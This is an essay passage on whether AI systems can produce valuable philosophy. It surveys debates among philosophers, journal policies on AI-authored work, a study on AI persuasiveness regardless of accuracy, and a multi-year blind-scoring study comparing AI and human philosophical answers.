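Dan Kaufman, a philosopher who has retired from teaching, thinks anyone waiting for such a verdict has misunderstood the subject. In a piece that Leiter Reports published in August 2026, he criticises colleagues who compare philosophy to the search for a cancer cure, where only the result matters. He thinks millennia of credible disagreement make it obvious that philosophers will never agree on a "pile of truths". For Kaufman, philosophy is much more like literature than science. It expresses a philosopher's history, outlook and voice, so it matters where an idea comes from. He adds that beauty,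 obligation and virtue all presuppose human feelings, which software lacks.

Weinberg is less hostile, but he too has doubts about the "answer-based conception of philosophy" behind Clay's system, Pensatura, and worries about a drive towards "philosophical efficiency". He says that a system that came close to working would be philosophically important.

A person can be told that something is true without understanding why, which is one reason to want more than answers. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and apply the explanation to new cases. A person who has only been told that Clara acted freely may not know what to say about Clara's brother, who steals because he is addicted to a drug. A contributor to the Leiter Reports thread made the similar point that thinking through why it is wrong to mistreat people can change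 your attitude towards them in a way that looking up the answer can't.

David Wallace, one of Kaufman's critics, asked whether the value of a philosophical work lies in the finished text or in the process of writing it. His example was *Elbow Room*, Daniel Dennett's book on free will. Most of its readers never met Dennett, so if the book is valuable because of its influence on them, an equally good book by an AI system could be valuable in the same way. Wallace guessed that AI wouldn't write one any time soon. Another reply was that both sides may be right, because a work can have one kind of value for its author and another for its readers. A philosopher may have good reason to work out the free will problem for herself, even if her readers don't care how she did it.

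An unnamed contributor told Kaufman that if there are philosophical truths, AI might help to find them, and if there are none, it is hard to see the point of philosophy. Kaufman answered that philosophy does make progress, though not the kind that many philosophers imagine. He said little about what kind it does make. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero suggested that philosophers may make progress by learning which arguments fail and why, and AI might be superb at that.

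Daniel Greco, who has been helping to train AI systems in philosophy, argues that their work is compatible with both the intrinsic and the practical value of the subject (Leiter Reports, *Philosopher Daniel Greco is training AI systems to replace him*, 2026). In an essay summarised in *Mini-Heap* (Weinberg, 2026), he also points out that if people lose something important when AI makes a discovery before they do, they seem to have gained something important too.

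Some people also need an answer whether or not they understand it. If a judge has to sentence Clara this month and can get a reliable answer on whether Clara deserves to suffer, the judge would be wrong to ignore it merely because someone else worked it out. Clay wants Pensatura to help with decisions like this.

The objection about understanding is strongest against a bare verdict. A system that knew the answer could also try to help people see it for themselves, as a good teacher does. Gettier's counterexamples about knowledge took up only three pages and convinced most philosophers. People wouldn't have to defer to anyone if the argument about Clara were that short and clear. If it were much longer, they would have to rely on the system's explanations, and they would need some way to tell whether they had understood the argument or only felt that they had.

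### Deciding what to read

People can't recognise a correct answer if they never read it. In July 2026, philosophers commenting on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* argued about whether to read AI-written work at all. The post presents an argument by Eric Schwitzgebel, who co-ran the experiments on the order of moral cases. He agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but says readers don't have time to check every detail, so they need "evidence about evidence". If an expert human wrote a text, that is some evidence that it deserves attention. He thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions partly for this reason.

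His argument depends on human experts being better philosophers than AI systems, which he believes they currently are. If a system became more reliable than the experts, the same argument would be a reason to read its work first.

Matthew Braham objected that nobody would refuse to read a solution to the Riemann hypothesis just because an AI had found it, and that people should treat a convincing account of why brain activity produces experience the same way. Kris Rhodes answered that a computer's mere claim to have proved the hypothesis would not yet be worth reading, though it might be in a few years. About four months later, Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude. But Rhodes also said that people could formally check such a proof, "unlike philosophy", and that difference remains.

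Patrick Lin agreed that philosophy is not like mathematics, since people can't currently know whether most philosophical claims are true. He also worried that people using AI could produce arguments faster than anyone could answer them. Braham replied that philosophers can check some claims, such as Kant's claim that his different statements of the basic moral law are equivalent. Braham thinks that claim is false. Checking claims like this would be a useful test of an AI system, but it wouldn't settle whether Clara acted freely, because that dispute is about which premises to accept.

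Correct work can be hard to pick out. Kenny Easwaran reported talking to a man at OpenAI who had used AI to generate about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems, but the man thought only about ten papers were worth reading. Sorting 1,000 papers on free will would be harder, because no proof checker could help.

Readers may also abandon a correct answer because it is hard to follow. One commenter used to assume that a difficult passage by a human author would make sense after enough work, but had no such confidence in difficult passages by Claude. This caution is reasonable while many of Claude's difficult passages are nonsense, but it would apply to the correct ones too.

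A month later, the leading journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* experimented by knowingly publishing an article mostly written by Claude. Simon Goldstein, who supplied the thesis, explains this in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*. The journal then banned AI-authored content. According to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, the journal states in its new policy that there are many other ways to share knowledge, but few ways to identify talented researchers. That reason for keeping AI out of a journal is no reason to doubt what an AI system says about free will.

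### Why persuasion is a poor test

AI systems are very persuasive whether or not what they say is accurate. If many libertarians read the system's argument and became compatibilists, people might therefore mistakenly take this as a sign that it was right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and human experts tried to change people's minds, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people.

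In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the proposals they expected to argue for best and had done about eight hours of paid research. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

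The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the human debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human replies, it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI that had beaten them.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People also couldn't tell when a persuader was unreliable. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as closely linked as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot, so a reader who feels that an AI system has helped her understand free will can't take that feeling as evidence that its claims were accurate.

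Suppose a system would convince 48% of libertarians if compatibilism were true and 40% if it were false. An undecided person who learns that the system convinced a randomly chosen libertarian should become only about 55% confident in compatibilism. If the system would convince 48% either way, her confidence should not change.

These experiments tested short conversations with members of the public, mostly about policy. Philosophers can spend months on an argument and publish objections to it. Much of the persuasion also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An argument that still convinced philosophers after years of criticism would have passed a harder test, but the test would be easier if AI systems with the same blind spots wrote most of the criticism.

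### When the standard changes

People's standards for good philosophy may also change, as they seem to have done in the three-year study *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* Its 16 participants were Chinese-speaking philosophy scholars and students, a few of whom dropped out. When the study began in 2023, nine were students and four were professors.

Each year, the participants wrote questions they thought would best distinguish human answers from AI ones. Eleven other philosophers, all with doctorates, answered one question each, and a language model answered all the questions. The participants scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. They used a scoring guide they had designed together, which covered accuracy, clarity, coherence, rigour, depth and originality.

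| Year | Model | Average score for AI answers | Average score for human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025, the AI answers scored higher on all six qualities, including originality, where they averaged 3.8 against 3.6. In interviews, however, the participants resisted AI in 2023, accepted it as a tool in 2024, and denied in 2025 that it could really think philosophically. They said it lacked originality, experience of the world and the courage to question its own premises.

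The comparison may have been unfair to the professors. Each received a randomly chosen question, perhaps outside their speciality, and 40 yuan a year (about $6) for taking part, so they may not have done their best work. With so few raters, the small difference in originality could also be due to chance. But the AI answers had clearly improved by the raters' standards.

One explanation is that the participants, who had designed the scoring guide to capture what makes philosophy good, demanded something else once AI did well on it. In interviews, they also said AI lacked the originality they had just credited it with in blind scoring.

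The other explanation is that they came to understand their standard better and realised they had been using clarity and rigour as signs of something else. Weinberg suggests that both explanations may be partly true.

Some evidence suggests that the demands were not invented to exclude AI. For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), Ye, Moore and colleagues interviewed 21 professional philosophers, who already complained that language models had no stable beliefs or memory and showed little initiative. In 2023, one of the 16 participants had likewise called ChatGPT a sophisticated parrot.

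The scores and the interviews may also have measured different things. The participants scored single answers, but some of their complaints were about conversations. One participant tried to show that a model's argument about free will led to an absurd conclusion, and the model responded by repeating its original points or bringing in an irrelevant theory. A system could write an excellent first answer and still respond badly to objections, and the scoring guide would not reveal this.

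Philosophers could find out by writing down their new standard before seeing the next model, then applying it to conversations with humans and AI systems without knowing which was which. The models in this study are old, and newer ones might respond to objections much better. If they did, and philosophers then added another requirement, it would become much more likely that philosophers were moving the goalposts.

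Blind scoring can't test a requirement that the author must have lived, suffered or cared about the question, because no text could meet it, however good the reasoning. Kaufman might still insist on this requirement, since he thinks philosophy expresses a person's outlook. But it would help people judge whether the system was right about Clara only if the system's lack of experience caused mistakes, which critics would then need to find in its argument.
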